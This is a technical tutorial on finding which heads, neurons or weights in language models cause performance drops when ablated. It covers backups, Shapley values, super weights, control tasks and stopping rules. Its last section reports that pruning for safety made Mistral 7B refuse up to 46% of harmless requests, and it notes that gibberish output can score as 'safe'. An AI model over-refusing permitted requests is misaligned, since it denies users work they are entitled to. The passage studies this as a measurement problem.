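Restoring A–D brings back 31 points and restoring E–H 19, so both halves contain something important. The two gains add up to the 50-point drop, which suggests that the halves work independently. If the gains had added up to much more than 50, something in one half could probably have stood in for something in the other. If they had added up to much less, the model would have needed components from both halves at once.

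With only eight heads, it's just as quick to restore them one at a time. Restoring C recovers 28 points, F recovers 16, and each of the others recovers 1, so C and F are the likely causes of the drop.

Halving is more useful for neurons. If a single neuron out of 28,672 caused a drop, 15 rounds of halving would find it, using 30 evaluations. If thousands of neurons each contributed a little, restoring either half would recover about half of the loss in every round. The search can then stop, because the batch contains no critical neuron.

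### Removing the suspects from the intact model

So far, C and F matter only in a model that has already lost 40 heads. The next test removes them from the intact model. In the example, the score stays at 96 without C, without F, and without both. The model must have had backups for them, and those backups must have been among the earlier 40. (This is a case of self-repair.)

The backups can be found the same way as the suspects, by leaving C and F out, putting the earlier 40 heads back in halves, and following the recovery. Suppose this leads to two heads, P and Q. Removing C and P from the intact model lowers the score to 68, and removing F and Q lowers it to 80. Removing P or Q alone doesn't change the score. The model therefore needs either C or P, and either F or Q. It would be wrong to report C and F as the heads behind the ability, even though removing them caused nearly all of the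 drop.

### Changing the order and comparing with random heads

Removing the components in a different order checks this result. The score must still end at 40, so the same total drop must occur at some point. Removing C and F first leaves the score at 96. It then falls by 28 when P is removed and by 16 when Q is removed. The drop now occurs at the backups, P and Q, instead of at the suspected components, C and F. A component with no backup would cause a similar drop wherever it came in the order.

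The last comparison is with random heads from the same layers. With the earlier 40 heads gone, removing C and F lowers the score by 44 points. Removing other pairs from the same two layers should lower it much less. If removing C and F lowers the score more than removing any of 19 random pairs does, an ordinary pair would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking that high. The comparison needs fresh questions and enough heads to choose from. If only three heads remain in each layer, there are only nine possible pairs, including C and F.

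### Averaging over removal orders

Removing C lowers performance by 28 points if P has already been removed, and has no effect otherwise. P is removed before C in half of all possible orders, so C's average effect is 14 points. This average is C's Shapley value, the score Held and Yang use for attention heads. P also gets 14 points, and F and Q get 8 each. The six other heads in the batch get 1 each, and the rest of the earlier 40 get 6 in total. These add up to 56, the total loss from removing all 48 heads.

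Shapley values divide the loss fairly between a head and its backup, but a head with no backup whose removal always lowered performance by 14 points would get the same value as C. The individual effects distinguish the two heads, since C's are all either 0 or 28 and the other head's are all 14. Anyone who estimates Shapley values should therefore keep the separate measurements as well as the average.

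Those measurements take a lot of computation. Because C's effects have a standard deviation of 14 points, estimating its value with a standard error of 1 point takes 14² = 196 random orders. In a model with 144 heads, each order takes about 144 evaluations, or roughly 28,000 in total. Held and Yang ran every evaluation on 512 examples, which would mean running the model on over 14 million examples.

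One of their two shortcuts was to stop removing heads in each order once fewer than half remained. This saves about half the work, but it favours effects that appear while most of the model is present, when a backup is more likely to still be present too. If the average covers only the removals that were tested, C's value falls from 14 to about 7.

The other shortcut was to stop testing a head once it seemed unlikely to be harmful. Held and Yang wanted to find heads that made a multilingual model worse, so they didn't need to know exactly how helpful the others were. Someone looking for critical components should instead stop testing heads that are clearly unimportant.

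The method did find harmful heads. In Chinese part-of-speech tagging, removing the 18 heads with negative values raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads gave 55.3%, and removing the 18 with the lowest gradient scores, which ignore whether an effect is helpful or harmful, gave 48.9%. Three separate runs picked the same set of harmful heads.

Exact values take little compute when there are only a few candidate components. Four components have only 16 subsets, so it's possible to test every combination and measure the joint effects directly.

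### Four outputs that fail only together

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested every combination in this way for two models to find the smallest set of "neurons" whose loss would ruin a language model. By "neuron" they mean a single output of one of a layer's weight matrices, which is usually different from a feed-forward neuron.

They fed each model one 30-token passage, added strong random noise to its embeddings 100 times, and ranked the outputs by how much they changed on average:

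importance(s) = average of |A_s(clean) − A_s(noisy)|

They then set outputs to zero cumulatively, one at a time from the top of the ranking, until the passage's perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

This worked on all 21 models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Zeroing five or fewer outputs was enough in twelve of them, and the most any model required was 45. But the severity of the "collapse" varied widely. Zeroing 3 outputs in Gemma-7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹, while zeroing 45 in Qwen2.5-32B raised it from 7.40 to 101.

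In three of the largest models, zeroing up to 1,000 outputs ranked by activation size or by gradient did far less damage than zeroing those picked by the noise ranking. The noise ranking also picked the same outputs for any passage of about ten tokens or more. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) likewise describes a set of "keystone neurons" that is stable across prompts.

The two models with full results for every combination are small versions of Llama 3.2, each with four critical outputs.

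| Outputs set to zero | Perplexity, 1B model | Perplexity, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Most of the smaller combinations did mild harm, although one set of three more than doubled the larger model's perplexity. Losing all four made both models worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000 because Llama 3 models choose between about 128,000 tokens. This means the damaged models were assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

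The four outputs look more like substitutes than like the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe, in which each one depends on the others. Any one of the four was enough to prevent the collapse. If each had needed the other three, losing one would have disabled them all.

Substitutes like these can make either basic test misleading when used alone. If the outputs are removed one at a time from the intact model, all four look harmless. If they are restored one at a time to the damaged model, each looks like the sole cause, because restoring any one of them is enough to repair the model.

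Testing pairs wouldn't have helped either. For the 1B model, summing the changes in loss from the single removals predicts a perplexity of 19.6 with all four outputs removed. Including interactions between pairs raises the prediction to 23.4, and including those among groups of three raises it to 38.3. Shapley values from the same results give each output about a quarter of the total increase in loss. Removing any one output alone multiplies perplexity by at most 1.03, but the Shapley values would be nearly the same if the four had independent effects and removing each one multiplied perplexity by 17.

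Perplexity may also understate the damage done before the collapse. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France, the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 74% with the first critical output removed, 46% with two removed, and 0.0005% with all three removed.

The method may not find the smallest possible set, because it removes everything above a cut-off in the ranking. Some of the 45 outputs in Qwen2.5-32B may have ranked highly even though removing them is harmless. Researchers can shrink the set by restoring one output at a time and leaving it restored if the model remains broken.

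### Checking what counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues report that the four critical outputs make up 6.43 × 10⁻⁸ of the neurons in the 1B model. That implies

4 / (6.43 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 62 million neurons

The paper doesn't explain the total. The model has 131,072 feed-forward neurons, with 8,192 in each of its 16 layers. Counting every output of every attention and feed-forward matrix gives about 377,000, and even counting each output once per token of the 30-token passage gives only about 11 million. Qin and colleagues' conference slides call the figure a share of "total parameters", but that doesn't fit either, since the model has about 1.2 billion parameters.

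Most of the critical outputs belong to the down projection, the matrix that holds the outgoing weights of all the neurons in a feed-forward layer. Each output is one dimension of what the layer adds to the residual stream, and every neuron contributes to it. Setting one output to zero in the 1B model therefore cuts one outgoing weight from each of the layer's 8,192 neurons but removes no neurons. The model has 2,048 of these outputs per layer, or 32,768 in total. Four would be about one in 8,000, which is still a very small share but much less extreme.

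Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 random outputs in attention layers and in the matrices that feed the neurons, and saw nothing close to the same collapse. But they don't report zeroing random outputs in the same down projection as a critical output, which would be the closest comparison.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, come closer to tracing a drop to particular components in two models that describe pictures. They zeroed as many random down-projection outputs as there were critical ones, and the effect was negligible. They also tested the gate projection, which has one output for each feed-forward neuron. Zeroing one of these outputs switches off the whole neuron.

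A few whole neurons can also be critical. Switching off five neurons in LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, raised perplexity from between 2 and 3 to between 7,000 and 10,000. The same five had this effect for all ten kinds of object in the pictures. Three were near the start of the language model and two near the end.

In InstructBLIP, another 7-billion-parameter model, it took between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons to cause a collapse in the same test, depending on the kind of object. Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA. However, they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by gradient, so the ranking may explain some of the difference. They acknowledge that smaller sets of neurons might also cause a collapse.

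For pictures of cars, the score for how well LLaVA's descriptions matched the pictures fell steadily from 31 to 21 as the first four neurons were removed, while perplexity barely changed. Someone looking only at perplexity would have attributed all the damage to the fifth neuron.

### When a single weight does the damage

A drop in performance can also be traced to a single weight rather than a whole neuron. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, which raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights raised perplexity only to 6.08.

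This "super weight" connects neuron 7,003 in one of the early layers to dimension 3,968 of the residual stream. If whole neurons were removed to produce the curve, performance would collapse when neuron 7,003 was removed, and the neuron would look critical. But one of its 12,288 weights could account for nearly all of the damage. Someone who zeroed dimension 3,968 of the layer's output would remove the same weight's effect and attribute the collapse to that dimension instead.

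Two more runs can distinguish these cases. The first zeroes only the suspected weight. The second restores that weight and zeroes the neuron's other outgoing weights. If performance collapses in the first run but not in the second, that one connection is critical and the rest of the neuron's output is not.

Finding the weight to test takes a single prompt. Each output of the down projection is a sum over the neurons in the layer:

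Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik · W_jk

Here X_ik is the activation of neuron k at token i, W_jk is the weight from that neuron to dimension j, and Y_ij is the result. If one product is far larger than the others, both the activation and the output stand out. Yu and colleagues plotted the largest input and output of the down projection in every layer and looked for a layer where both spiked. The input spike gives the neuron k and the output spike gives the dimension j, which together locate the weight W_jk. They then zeroed that weight and repeated the search until the largest spikes had mostly gone.

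The super weights listed in "The Super Weight in Large Language Models" suggest that the right kind of component to trace a drop to varies between models. The small Phi-3 model has six super weights, which belong to just two neurons that each write to the same three dimensions. OLMo-7B has four, each in a different neuron and layer, and all of them write to dimension 269. Tracing a drop to a single neuron is therefore reasonable in Phi-3, but the shared dimension is a better candidate in OLMo-7B.

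Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment. Zeroing the published super weights ruined all five models they tried, raising OLMo-7B's perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a curve based on that test would have hidden most of the damage. In five other models they zeroed the largest weights, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights matter only in some models. But the super weight in Llama-7B isn't its largest weight, so those five models may have super weights that a search by size missed.

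Removing a super weight probably does much of its damage by eliminating one extremely large activation, which the weight creates at a particular token position and which persists through the later layers. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight in Llama-7B but restored this activation by hand, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which could be a copying error. The recovery on the other five tests is 31%. Either way, more than half of the damage must have had another cause.

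The critical outputs in Qin and colleagues' models may work similarly. The team rescaled the seven critical outputs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose intact perplexity was 5.54. Halving the outputs raised perplexity to 6.09 and reversing their signs raised it to 25.8, but setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. Performance seems to depend on these values being large, even if they have the wrong sign. Replacing each output with its average at the same token position would show whether it supplies anything more than a constant.

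### Separating suspects that overlap

Two candidate groups of components can also overlap, so that a performance drop caused by losing one group is attributed to the other. Yin and Steinhardt encountered this problem when they compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model 50 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much of a head's attention went to the token that an induction head would copy. For the function-vector score, they took prompts with shuffled example answers, replaced the head's output with its average on correct prompts for the same task, and measured how much more strongly the model then predicted the right answer.

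They then removed between 1% and 20% of heads from the top of each ranking, replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on their 19 test tasks, with 100 prompts each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most. Removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random ones, and the curves for function-vector and induction heads converged as more heads were removed. Both kinds of head therefore seemed to matter for learning a task from examples.

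However, the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five, but because of the correlation, the overlap grew as more heads were removed from each ranking.

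Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, but spared the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores when removing induction heads, and the 2% with the highest induction scores when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads was still very damaging. Most of the harm from removing induction heads in the first test had therefore come from heads that also had high function-vector scores.

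The rule protects few heads compared with the number removed. In the largest Pythia model, it protects about 20 of the 1,024 heads, while the test removes up to 205. The induction result is still convincing, because removing even a set that contained moderately strong function-vector heads did no more harm than removing a random one. The function-vector result is clearest at the left of the curve, where the removed set contains fewer heads that also have high induction scores.

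The conclusions held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs with zeros, or with the output of another random head. They also removed random heads from one chosen layer at a time, to see how much the choice of layer mattered. That control is cruder than removing the same number of random heads from each layer as there are suspected heads in it. The largest Pythia model they tested has 32 heads per layer, so at 5% sparsity the control removes every head in the chosen layer and 19 from other layers.

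Induction heads may still contribute to these tasks even if removing them has about the same effect as removing random heads, because other heads may compensate for the loss. The result also may not hold for smaller models, since removing either kind of head had a similar effect in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

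## Monitoring core capability while components are removed

Restoring a component can bring a mathematics score back even if the component has nothing to do with mathematics. A model that can no longer write fluently, follow the answer format or stop writing will fail a mathematics test, along with most others. So a fall in the target score may mean that the model has lost the target ability, or that it has lost the core capability on which every score depends. To distinguish the two, researchers need to run other tests on the same pruned models at the same sparsity levels.

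### Correct answers that never end

Siam and colleagues let their models write up to 1,024 tokens and recorded how often the output failed to stop or fell into a loop. With about 30% of its neurons removed, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did this on 99.7% of problems but still scored 68.69%. The scoring program looked for a final answer in a box, as the prompt requested, and accepted it even if the model kept writing afterwards. On at least 902 of the 1,319 problems, the model gave the right answer and then failed to stop.

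A stricter scoring rule would produce a very different curve from the same outputs.

| Neurons removed | Score as published | Endless output | Highest possible score if the output must end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.14% | 92.19% | 2.43% | 92.19% |
| 15.54% | 89.16% | 16.91% | 83.09% |
| 20.27% | 85.67% | 27.52% | 72.48% |
| 25.00% | 82.87% | 45.72% | 54.28% |
| 30.41% | 68.69% | 99.70% | 0.30% |

This model's curve bends most clearly at 25%, where endless output also jumps from under half of the problems to nearly all of them. The model got 187 more problems wrong at that step. Siam and colleagues distinguish loops that follow a complete answer from loops that interrupt the reasoning before the model reaches an answer. They report that the second kind becomes more frequent with pruning, but they don't give counts at each level, so the 187 extra failures could come from incorrect mathematics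 or from loops that began before the mathematics was finished.

The 7-billion-parameter code model failed differently. It had lost half its accuracy by 35% sparsity, with endless output on only 13% of prompts.

In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) distinguished unfinished answers from wrong ones in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They removed individual weights rather than whole components from a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it on mathematics problems that the intact version had solved. Raising sparsity from 50% to 60% increased the share of unfinished answers from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the unfinished answers contained the right result, which typically appeared about an eighth of the way through.

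On a harder set of competition problems, at 50% sparsity, letting the model generate four times as much text cut unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5% but left accuracy nearly unchanged.

They also checked whether the pruned model could still predict when to stop. They gave it the intact model's reasoning and measured the probability it assigned to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the intact model had produced it. On the first set of problems, that probability was 0.92 at 60% sparsity and 0.04 at 70%. So at 60% the pruned model could usually identify a good place to stop but often failed to reach one in its own text, and at 70% it had mostly lost the ability to identify one too.

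Accuracy here stays above 93% at 60% sparsity when only finished answers are counted. This could overstate the model's capability, because the problems it fails to finish may be the hard ones.

### Reading the target and core curves together

There are four basic combinations, and they support quite different conclusions.

| What happens | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
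| The target falls and the core tests hold | The removed components matter more to the target test than to the others | The target test is more fragile, or needs longer answers |
| Both fall together | The components matter to something widely used | The target ability may be intact but unable to show |
| The core tests fall first | Later target losses say little about the target ability | The target test may tolerate damage that ruins other uses |
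| Neither falls | The model can do without these components in its present state | Backups may be compensating, or the tests may be too easy |

Shrestha and colleagues saw most of these cases when they removed single layers. They measured text quality by how often four-token sequences recurred and how similar the outputs were to one another. Text quality stayed largely intact near the sharp drops in mathematics and code performance in Qwen and Llama. Removing layer 2 of Qwen increased repetition and lowered performance. Removing layer 24 of Mistral caused a spike in repetition but no matching drop in task scores, because the model gave a valid answer before rambling.

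Sorting the wrong answers by type of error can further narrow down why performance on the target task fell. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced parentheses, which is a loss of a skill that programming needs. Removing some Mistral layers led to badly formatted code blocks. Those failures may have little to do with programming, because bad formatting can make the grading program reject an answer whatever the quality of the code.

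When both curves fall, the components responsible may serve many tasks at once. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found such "universal heads" in some models and filtered them out before looking for task-specific ones. Removing two of the remaining heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K performance by 35%, while removing the top five mathematics heads left its general language abilities largely unaffected. This is good evidence of specificity only because the general tests ran on the same damaged model.

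### Some abilities fail sooner under any pruning

Even when only the target score falls, the result can be misleading, because some tests are more fragile than others. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2024) compared how well models recall facts learned in training with how well they use information supplied in the prompt. They removed individual weights from four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, using a method that also adjusts the remaining weights.

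The tasks move gradually from recalling facts to using information in the prompt. In the closed-book version, the model sees only a question. In the open-book version, it also gets a passage containing the answer. A third version supplies a passage with a made-up answer that contradicts the facts, so a model that relies on memory will get it wrong. In the last group of tasks, the model sees 32 labeled lists of numbers and has to work out the rule to label a new list.

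| Task | Highest sparsity with less than 5% relative loss |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 30–40% |
| Open-book questions | 50–60% |
| Questions with a made-up answer in the passage | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples | 60–70% |

The pruning method did not target knowledge, though someone who tested only factual recall might conclude at 40% sparsity that it did. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to model size in general, because the same gap appeared between separately trained large and small models.

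The 5% rule understates the damage to label-learning tasks, some of which have only two possible labels. If guessing scores 50%, a fall from 60% to 57% is a relative loss of only 5%, but it removes 30% of the margin over guessing. Jin and colleagues found the same resilience when they made one of these tasks harder, so the ordering is probably right. The exact percentages are specific to their models, tasks and pruning method.

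The form of the answer also matters. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed either the attention half or the feed-forward half of eight layers in Mistral 7B, then averaged scores over five multiple-choice tests and five tests that require written answers.

| Model | Parameters | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
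| Intact | 7.1 billion | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| Without eight attention halves | 6.8 billion | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| Without eight feed-forward halves | 5.7 billion | 64.3 | 0.8 |

Guessing would score about 40 on these multiple-choice tests, so removing the feed-forward halves reduced the margin above chance by roughly 17%, compared with a 96% reduction in the written-answer score. This gap is much too large to result from the different baselines.

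He and colleagues trace part of the difference to the step that turns the model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. If pruning changes the score of token i by Δz_i, the resulting shift in the probabilities is approximately

KL ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. T is the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, and the variance gives more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The damage comes from uneven changes among the likely tokens, which can make a different token the most likely. A multiple-choice test usually compares only a few answer letters, and their relative order changed less.

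When a model generates text, it also takes each token it chooses as input for the next. Once the pruned and intact models choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and later differences build on earlier ones. When He and colleagues tested a pruned Qwen model on one word problem, its outputs were much closer to the intact model's at the first token than at later ones. A single word problem is weak evidence for how quickly the gap grows, but the mechanism applies to anything a model generates token by token.

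Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, asked the same questions in free-answer and multiple-choice form, so the subject matter did not differ. They used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with half its weights removed individually. As a fraction of the accuracy it could lose, the model lost 0.21 on free answers and 0.05 on multiple choice. Of the questions the intact model got right in both forms, the pruned model could answer 12% of those in English and 50% of those in Bengali only when it saw the options.

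In these cases the first token of the right answer typically still ranked third or fourth among the pruned model's predictions. Sampling ten answers per question confirmed that pruning had only lowered the right answer's rank. Accuracy on the single most likely answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a correct answer among the ten fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

A multiple-choice test can therefore hide a loss of usable knowledge, and a free-answer test can exaggerate a loss of stored knowledge.

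### Comparing models with equal general damage

Scores on some tests collapse early under any pruning, so a drop in the target score should be compared with the drops that other removals cause. A random set of the same size is an imperfect comparison because it can do a different amount of general damage. Removing the heads that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro selected from GPT-2-XL left its predictions of ordinary text intact, while removing the same number at random ruined them. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), removing the 10% of expert neurons ranked highest for code reduced two programming scores to 0.40% or less in all six models. Removing the same number of low-importance neurons lowered the scores by less than five points.

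A pruned model can be badly damaged on one measure and nearly intact on another. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, free-answer accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 points in Swahili. Monitoring core capability only in English would have missed the larger loss.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, take sparsity off the axes altogether. They choose a dataset for the ability to be removed and another for the abilities to be kept, and score each neuron n by

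score(n) = I(target, n) / (I(retained, n) + ε)

where I is the neuron's average absolute activation on a dataset and ε is a tiny constant. They remove the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculate the scores in the damaged model, and repeat. Then they plot the loss of accuracy on the target data against the loss on the retained data. If pruning harmed both equally, the points would lie on the diagonal. The further a curve rises above it, the more selective the removal.

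For a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the target was computer code and the retained data was general text with most of the code filtered out. When next-token accuracy had fallen by 5% on general text, it had fallen by about 35% on code. When the drop on code reached around 80%, the drop on general text was about 20%. The removed neurons were clearly more important to code, but the 80% drop also reflected considerable general damage to the model. In a separate comparison, perplexity rose 64-fold on code while doubling on general text, which corresponds to increases in average loss of 4.16 and 0.69, a ratio of six to one.

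How selective a removal looks depends on which other capabilities researchers compare with the targeted one. Pochinkov and Schoots found that Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Using only ordinary prose as a control would not have revealed the overlap between programming languages.

They also tested pruning on toxic comments. They pruned GPT-2 Large until its perplexity, used here to measure general damage, had risen by 0.5, the same increase that an earlier fine-tuning method had caused. The share of its generated comments that were toxic fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. The small change in perplexity makes it unlikely that the model had merely stopped writing sensible comments.

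The same idea gives a second random baseline, matched to the ranking on held-out loss instead of sparsity. Suppose removing the 10% of heads ranked highest for a task lowers the target score by 30 points and raises the loss on held-out text by 0.1. If removing a random 4% raises the loss by the same amount but lowers the target score by only 8 points, the ranked heads are much more specific to the task than random ones. The ranking could still look worthless at equal sparsity, because removing a random 10% might lower the target score by 35 points while raising the loss by 0.6. The equal-sparsity comparison is still useful for judging how much damage a ranking does overall.

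A second removal with the opposite effect is even better evidence, because if one kind of test were simply more fragile, its scores should fall more after both removals. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons separately for 46 tasks in six models and removed the top 0.1% for each task. Removing neurons selected for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason. Removing the neurons for physical reasoning instead led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

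### The distractor tasks in the neuron-pruning experiment

Siam and colleagues included such a control. The reverse order, which had ruined performance on mathematics and code by the time sparsity reached about 10%, left performance on reading-comprehension questions and everyday conversation relatively stable. The selective order harmed these distractor tasks most, more than random removal did. Each order therefore harmed the tasks it was expected to harm, which supports the claim that some neurons matter more to the target.

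The measurement behind the distractor result is weak, however. For 200 prompts from each task, they compared the pruned model's response with the intact model's response and averaged two automatic similarity scores:

similarity = (BERTScore + SBERT cosine similarity) / 2

The reading questions were scored with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts in context, and the conversations with SBERT, which turns a whole text into one vector. Neither checks whether a response is correct. An answer that names the wrong person in an otherwise identical sentence can still closely resemble the intact model's answer, and a good reply can lose points for using different words. The intact models specialise in mathematics or code, so their replies may not be a good standard for conversation.

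The choice of tasks is a bigger problem, because the prompts Siam and colleagues used to define selectivity came from the same two datasets as the distractor tests. The reverse order keeps the neurons that were relatively more active on those kinds of prompt, so good performance there is partly a result of how the neurons were ranked. A third subject that played no part in the ranking would have been a fairer test.

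Answer length is another possible explanation, because a reading question or a casual exchange usually needs only a sentence or two. Under reverse pruning, the models may have lost either their mathematical ability or the ability to keep any long answer coherent. Asking for a long explanation of an unrelated topic, such as how a bill becomes law, would help distinguish these possibilities.

The distractor results also make the selective curve, with its sharp bend at 25%, harder to interpret. The selective pruning order is meant to protect mathematics, but it removes the neurons associated with ordinary questions and conversation first, which damages general abilities. At 30%, the model produces endless output on nearly every problem, so the bend isn't good evidence that the last batch contained mathematics neurons.

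### A control set and a stopping rule

A useful control set needs tests that fail for different reasons.

| Control | What to record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out text from several sources and languages | Average loss on each source | General damage to prediction |
| Factual questions | Accuracy on the same questions with and without answer options | Lost knowledge, or knowledge the model can no longer produce |
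| Reasoning in an unrelated subject | Accuracy and the probability of the right answer | Damage to reasoning in general |
| Free writing as long as a typical target answer | Unfinished outputs, repetition, format errors and a coherence rating | Trouble producing long text |
| A task close to the target | The same kinds of score as for the target | An ability wider than the one named |

For a mathematics model, the close task might be logic puzzles in the same answer format. If performance falls on mathematics but not on the puzzles, a formatting failure is unlikely to be the cause.

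Held-out loss alone is not enough to monitor core capability while components are removed. Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Cost of Compression* that perplexity is too general a measure of retained knowledge and that benchmark scores are too easy to inflate. On their own curves for question-answering models, they drew a line at the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. This baseline is worth including on other curves, because it can be well above 50% on a yes-or-no test where one answer is more common than the other.

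Text generation also needs several measures. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that repetition gets worse after pruning, and cites evidence that side effects can appear while perplexity and accuracy look intact. But a low repetition rate doesn't always mean the text is good, and a falling rate can be mistaken for recovery. In *ShortOPD* (2026), repetition in a small Qwen model rose steadily until 12 of its 36 layers were removed. It then fell as further removals made the text too incoherent for loops to form, and reached 100% only when the model was nearly empty.

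*Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a similar warning about unfinished answers. A model can finish nearly every answer and still get them all wrong. If most answers are unfinished and researchers measure repetition only in the finished ones, the figure describes a small and unusual sample.

These measurements can feed a stopping rule. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest a maximum drop in accuracy on the retained data as one possible criterion. A fuller version might end the interpretable part of the curve at the first level where any of the following happens:

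- average loss on any held-out source rises by more than 0.1, which is about a 10% rise in perplexity
- a control task loses more than 10% of its margin above chance
- unfinished outputs rise by more than 5 percentage points

The limits are a matter of judgement, but they have to be set before anyone sees the target curve. Otherwise it's easy to choose ones that keep only the convenient drops. The tests also need enough questions to detect a drop as small as the limit. If a model scores 65% on four-option questions, 10% of its margin over random guessing is 4 points, which is roughly two standard errors of the difference between two independent scores on 1,000 questions each. With 100 questions, chance alone would often produce a drop that large.

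Measurement can continue beyond the stopping point, but a target drop there no longer counts as evidence of a specific loss. Applying just the limit on unfinished outputs to Siam and colleagues' selective curves gives these ranges:

| Model | Last level before the limit | Target accuracy, intact | Target accuracy at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 10.14% | 94.47% | 92.19% |
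| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 20.00% | 84.00% | 68.92% |
| Code, 7 billion | 15.54% | 85.37% | 74.39% |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 10.00% | 62.80% | 45.12% |

The bend at 25% in the larger mathematics model falls well outside its range. The smaller code model's steep first loss stays inside, with no endless output at all at that level, so it's a better place to look for components that matter to programming. (These rates come from target-type prompts, because Siam and colleagues don't report them for the distractors. A proper control would use unrelated prompts, where a failure to stop can't be a side effect of struggling with the target task.)

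### When incoherence passes for a change of disposition

The same error is harder to spot when the target is a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. When a model starts producing nonsense, its score for harmful behaviour falls along with its mathematics score, but the fall in harmful behaviour looks like an improvement.

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make Mistral 7B safer by removing individual weights that were more active during unsafe responses than safe ones. They compared removing 3% of weights in one pass with removing about the same share in stages, using a search to decide where to cut next. An AI judge rated the usefulness of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

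| Model | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Pruned in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Pruned in stages with search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The one-pass removal halved the rate of unsafe responses, but the model's usefulness also collapsed. A model that produces gibberish can score as safer because a response counted as unsafe only if a classifier flagged it and it contained no stock refusal phrase. Gibberish is unlikely to be flagged, so it would usually count as safe.

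A clearer example is one of the comparison methods, which fine-tunes a model to answer harmful requests with random text. The resulting model produced no unsafe responses, and the judge gave its replies to harmful requests an average of 1.04 out of 10.

The staged version gives better evidence of a real change in behaviour. Its usefulness fell by less than a point, and its refusals of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. However, it also refused twice as many harmless requests that sounded suspicious. The gap between the two refusal rates widened from 33 to 47 points, so the model distinguished the two kinds of request better, but much of the change was a general increase in refusals.

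Pruning can also make models refuse less. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from small models and found that refusals of unsafe requests fell from 66–97%, depending on the model family, to 29–51%. Refusal rates for harmless and unsafe requests again need to be read together, because the harmless rate alone can make a pruned model look much improved. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and one form of light retraining, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

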